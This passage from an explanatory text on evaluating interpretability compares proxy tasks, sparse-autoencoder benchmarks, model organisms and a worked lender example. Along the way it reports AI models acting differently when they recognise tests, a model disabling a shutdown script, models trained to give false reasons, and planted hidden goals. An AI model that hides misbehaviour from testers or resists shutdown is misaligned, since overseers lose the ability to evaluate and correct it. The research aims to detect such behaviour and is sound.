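comes close to the measurements. Suppose there are two factors, speed of reading and coverage of the whole model. A bedside decision might need them in amounts 0.9 and 0.1, and a short rule list might supply 0.8 and 0.3. The predicted performance is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. For a review of a lender's whole policy, with needs of 0.1 and 0.9, the same rule list gets only 0.35.

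A table of 50 tasks and 20 methods has 1,000 cells, but with two factors the software has only 140 numbers to estimate, so a few hundred measurements might be enough. The factors would come without names, and researchers would have to work out what each one meant. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered some guesses about the tasks:

- Global or local: a scientist may want the patterns in a whole model, while a refused applicant wants the reason for one decision.
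- Time available: a nurse may have seconds to read an explanation, and an investigator looking for discrimination may have hours.
- Expertise: users differ in which facts they treat as a single unit and in how much detail they expect.
- Gap in the problem statement: people need explanations when nobody has fully specified what the model should do. An engineer with a list of dangerous situations for a self-driving car needs something different from one who wants to know whether the car is safe in cities generally.

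They also listed factors on which methods can differ, including what the basic units of an explanation are, how many it has and whether it defines new units from old ones. Researchers can vary one of these factors at a time in a cheap experiment, as Lage and colleagues did when they introduced new concepts into rules about aliens.

Filling in the table is expensive because every cell requires an experiment on a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a shared collection of loan discrimination cases in which a method's output would have to help a lawyer. Experts would be paid to evaluate each new method. Three years later, *Explanation from Specification* (2020) still described the table as a project. The paper proposed starting from the factors instead, by finding out what a task requires and then designing an algorithm to match. The experiments on people in the previous section fill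 in scattered cells, but they used such different tasks and participants that their results are hard to combine.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, filled in a complete table of a related kind, with language models in place of human readers. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow hidden decision trees, for example about which cars to buy. Researchers call a model trained to have a known property a model organism. A third of these models learned to explain their answers truthfully, a third learned to give false reasons, and a third learned to answer without explaining. A stronger language model then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability method, and guessed the rule. This table shows how often the guessed rule predicted the model's other decisions:

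| Information added to the ten decisions | Truthful models (%) | Models that don't explain (%) | Models that give false reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (estimates each input's effect) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

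Asking the model was the best method when the model was truthful, but slightly worse than using no method when it was not. A researcher who tested only truthful models would therefore have recommended a method that fails on deceptive ones. The table suggests that Doshi-Velez and Kim's list of factors should also include whether the model's account of itself can be trusted.

### Naming the goal first

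Researchers who have no such table must judge for themselves whether a task is relevant. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by the company's interpretability team, offers a rule. The team first names the real goal, which it calls a North Star, and then chooses a task it can attempt now. The task is a good proxy only if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they had moved closer to the goal. Otherwise, they should find another task.

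The essay's main example concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference to suppress its awareness of being tested. Its rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8 percent. The goal is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to do this with a current model. Success is informative because the current model already has the problem. It isn't conclusive, because the change to the model's activity might itself have caused some misbehaviour. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check.

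The rule came partly from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal state into features. The team spent much of 2024 on them and mostly measured progress by reconstruction error at a given number of active features. New designs lowered the error, but nobody knew how low it had to be for the features to be useful for a particular purpose. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but seemed unrealistic.

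They learned more from testing specific predictions. A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal activity. The team expected a probe built on a few autoencoder features to work better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it would rely on meaningful features instead of accidents of the training data. This was mostly false. Autoencoders also performed poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. They did help researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model recognises a person's name. The team concluded that autoencoders are useful for discovery but that a purpose-built dataset works better when researchers already know what they want to study. It moved most of its effort elsewhere, a decision that years of lower reconstruction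 error would not have helped it make.

Ranking designs by reconstruction error can also give a different order than ranking them by task performance. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that one design was far better at separating concepts, even though its reconstruction was slightly worse.

### Checking the task scores

Replacing reconstruction error with a task score does not guarantee a better measure, because task scores can be unreliable too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of the tests in that collection. Chanin argued that a good score should track true quality where it is known, rise during training, stay nearly the same across repeated tests, separate candidates by more than its noise, and rank them the same way under settings that should be interchangeable.

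Two tests failed several of these requirements. In one, the researcher trains a classifier on data with a misleading pattern, such as all the doctors being men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features linked to gender are switched off. In the other, the researcher switches off the features linked to one category, such as a profession, and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse. When Chanin switched off 500 features, both scores fell during the autoencoder's training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With 50 features, the second test averaged 0.094 over five runs on the same autoencoder, but two autoencoders would have to differ by about 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

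Chanin also trained four similar autoencoders three times each from different random starting points. On many of the tests, a different autoencoder won each time, so a researcher who ran such a test once would mostly be choosing at random. Different scores also gave almost unrelated rankings of these autoencoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a set that differed more.

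Reconstruction error separated the candidates more clearly than any task score did. But the DeepMind team complained that it did not know what reconstruction error indicated, so precision alone is a poor reason to go back to it. Using more tasks may be better. The most reliable test in the audit covered 113 datasets, while an older version covered five.

### Finding a planted goal

The DeepMind team argues that a proxy task can require understanding, despite the common objection that such tasks are too narrow to measure it. They cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which one group of researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Success was easy to judge because the right answer was known.

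Google DeepMind also points out a flaw in this test. The investigators had a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant the goal, and these were obviously suspicious. Some successful methods amounted to an elaborate search for odd documents, and might not work on a model that acquired its goal another way. A hidden-goal test should therefore include a comparison group that can search the data but has no access to the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues included a similar comparison when they gave one guesser only ten decisions.

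The proxy task can also be to predict what will change a model's behaviour. DeepMind's researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the reasoning it wrote before acting and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. If so, a clearer instruction should stop it from disabling the script. They added a statement that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model always complied. If it had still resisted, they would have had to give up the explanation. In later work by another group, some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation does not cover every model.

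### Objections to proxy tasks

The DeepMind team acknowledges that a proxy task can stop tracking its goal once people start to optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss every model that lied without one. The team advises researchers to look regularly for ways a proxy could fail, test on different kinds of input, and change the proxy when it no longer tracks the goal.

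The Sonnet 4.5 case shows why the choice of what to optimise matters. If the researchers had searched for the intervention that produced the most misbehaviour, they might have found one that caused misbehaviour instead of revealing it. They had to select interventions by how well each one suppressed awareness of the test, and keep the rate of misbehaviour as an independent result. The team's advice seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't specify what evidence would show that a proxy had stopped working. Researchers can write down, before they start, which result would make them drop the proxy.

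People may also settle for success on the task and stop trying to understand the model. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) compares this to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. The fix may fail when conditions change, and nobody will know why. Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, adds that two explanations of a model, one of them that it is scheming, can predict the same behaviour in every test. Looking inside the model may be the only way to tell which is correct.

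One measure Gao proposes is to replace a feature's activity with the activity predicted from a written explanation of the feature, then check whether the model still performs well. Another is causal scrubbing, the test that swaps activity within a circuit. But every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

The DeepMind team replies that incomplete understanding has already been enough for useful work, and that attempts at full understanding should also have to show results on tasks. One commenter on Gao's essay calls full understanding unattainable, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and being certain about even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each side is right about something important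 and misses something else.

How much this objection matters depends on the task. If people can succeed without understanding the model, their success is no evidence that they understand it. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves, for example, only about half of the people who predicted the AI's answers well could describe its rule. The DeepMind team's reply works for tasks that people could hardly complete without the right explanation, and identifying those tasks requires a comparison group.

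Some researchers also fear that a focus on tasks discourages basic science. A commenter on the DeepMind essay points out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It suggests exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for a task that confirms the findings. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began this way, when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Proxy tasks may therefore matter more for checking an idea than for finding one.

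### Why tree depth failed to measure difficulty

Planted rules seem ideal for proxy tasks because researchers know the right answer. They also need to know how hard each rule is to find, or they may think a method is good when the rule was just easy. Zhong and colleagues controlled difficulty by varying the depth of the planted decision tree from 1 to 4. Every path through a tree of depth 3 tests three different fields, such as price, brand and condition, so they treated its rule as depending on exactly three fields.

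Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, showed that this was often wrong. They studied 80 of the models that decide about cars and found that rules were easier to recover from models with better general knowledge and conversation skills. The same pattern appeared for the guesser, which saw only ten decisions and had no other interaction with the model. The model's general ability could not have helped that guesser, so something else had to explain why capable models seemed easier to interpret.

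This happened because many deep trees contain simple rules. Consider a tree of depth 2 with two yes/no fields, where each of the four leaves receives a quarter of the cases. Zhong and colleagues kept the outputs roughly balanced, so two leaves must output "yes" and two "no", which allows six arrangements. In four of these, only one field affects the output, so the tree is as simple as a single question despite its depth. In the other two, the rule resembles the lamp with two working switches. Neither field alone predicts the output better than chance, so no single question can approximate the tree.

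To measure this, Wang and colleagues tested every single-field rule on 100 of the model's inputs and recorded the highest accuracy.

| Depth of the planted tree | Average accuracy of the best single field (%) | Rules that one field reproduces exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 82.8 | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5 | 0 of 20 |

One tree of depth 3 approved used cars and refused all others, and all nine methods in the study recovered that rule exactly. Another tree of depth 3 depended on brand, number of seats and price. Predictions from its best single field were about 56 percent accurate, and the methods averaged 63 percent.

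Among trees of the same depth, the accuracy of the best single field correlated with each method's success (rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.78). It also correlated with the models' general knowledge (0.36) and conversation skills (0.34), apparently because training a model to follow a simple rule does less damage to its other abilities. When the researchers controlled for this accuracy, the link between a model's abilities and the methods' success fell to nearly zero.

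The ranking of methods in Zhong and colleagues' table still holds despite this problem, because every method was tested on the same models. Comparisons between depths are much harder to interpret. The best single field is also only a rough measure of difficulty. Its score would be 50 percent for both a two-switch lamp and a ten-switch lamp, although the ten-switch rule is far harder to discover from examples.

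Wang and colleagues found two other weaknesses in tests of this type. When they ran the same method five times on one model of depth 3, the method's accuracy ranged from 47 to 87 percent, so a single run is weak evidence. The original training had also made the models worse at ordinary conversation, and some could not explain their answers. Because of this damage, a method might fail on such a model but work on a normal one. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring how closely a model organism resembles the original model in other respects, but warn that people could over-optimise those measures too.

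### How a lender could choose a proxy

Suppose a lender wants to know, before using an opaque credit model, whether the model rejects people for reasons the lender could not defend. The lender plans to fit surrogate trees and have loan officers read them. It has six ways of fitting a tree, labelled A to F, and could produce hundreds more by adjusting their settings. It needs a score it can compute quickly to choose among them.

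The lender wants to know whether its officers can use this tree to find an unacceptable reason if the model has one. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the question is global, the readers are experts with hours available, and the gap is that nobody can list every unacceptable reason in advance. The lender considers four proxies and decides before collecting any data what would make it drop each one.

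| Proxy | Why it might track the goal | Result that would make the lender drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer leaves | Officers can check every path in a small tree | Officers find fewer reasons with the two smallest trees than with the two largest |
| Fidelity on past applications | A tree that disagrees with the model may misstate its reasons | The tree with the highest fidelity is in the bottom half for reasons found |
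| Agreement after changes | A tree that uses the same facts as the model should react to the same changes | Officers find fewer than half of the reasons with the top-scoring tree |
| Officers' predictions | People who understand the model should be able to predict it | Officers predict over 80 percent of decisions with some tree but find under a quarter of the reasons |

To measure agreement after changes, the lender changes one fact at a time in real applications and runs the model on each new version. The score is the share of changes that reverse the model's decision and also reverse the tree's.

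For the human test, the lender trains four models that resemble the real one and plants an unacceptable reason in each, such as a penalty for living in certain districts. It checks that the four are about as accurate as the real model, that the planted reasons affect similar shares of refusals, and that no single field reveals the planted reason. 28 officers each examine all four models. For each model, an officer gets either a tree fitted by a method they haven't used yet or only a list of past decisions. This gives 16 attempts for each of the six methods and 16 without a tree. Each officer also examines a fifth model with no planted reason, so that the lender can count false alarms.

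Suppose the results are as follows, with each tree's figures averaged over the four models:

| Method | Reasons found (of 16) | Leaves | Fidelity (%) | Agreement after changes (%) | Officers' predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 12 | 93 | 81 | 86 |
| B | 11 | 20 | 95 | 84 | 78 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 91 | 70 | 90 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 94 | 62 | 80 |
| E | 5 | 30 | 97 | 66 | 65 |
| F | 3 | 4 | 90 | 40 | 84 |
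| No tree | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Rank correlation with reasons found | – | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

The lender drops the number of leaves because officers found 10 planted reasons with the two smallest trees and 16 with the two largest. It drops fidelity because method E has the highest fidelity but ranks fifth in planted reasons found. This could happen if E's trees replaced the applicant's district with a permitted fact that usually goes with it, as in the misleading explanations of the bail model. The lender drops officers' predictions because officers with method F's tiny trees predicted 84 percent of decisions but found hardly more planted reasons than officers who had no tree.

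Agreement after changes remains a candidate, but the evidence for it is still weak. Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, and 12 of those rankings match the officers' results at least this well, so a useless proxy would do so one time in 60. If all four proxies were useless, the chance that at least one would match this well would be about one in 15. The officers' results are also noisy, so the difference between 11 and 10 reasons means nothing.

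The lender can now use the surviving proxy to search through several hundred trees, but the search may find one that scores well for the wrong reasons. Before relying on the winning method, the lender should plant new reasons of a different kind, such as a penalty for applying at night, and test the method on officers who did not take part in the first round. If they find fewer than half of these reasons, the lender should drop this proxy too. It should run a new test with the same limit whenever the mix of applicants changes substantially, such as when it opens in another region.
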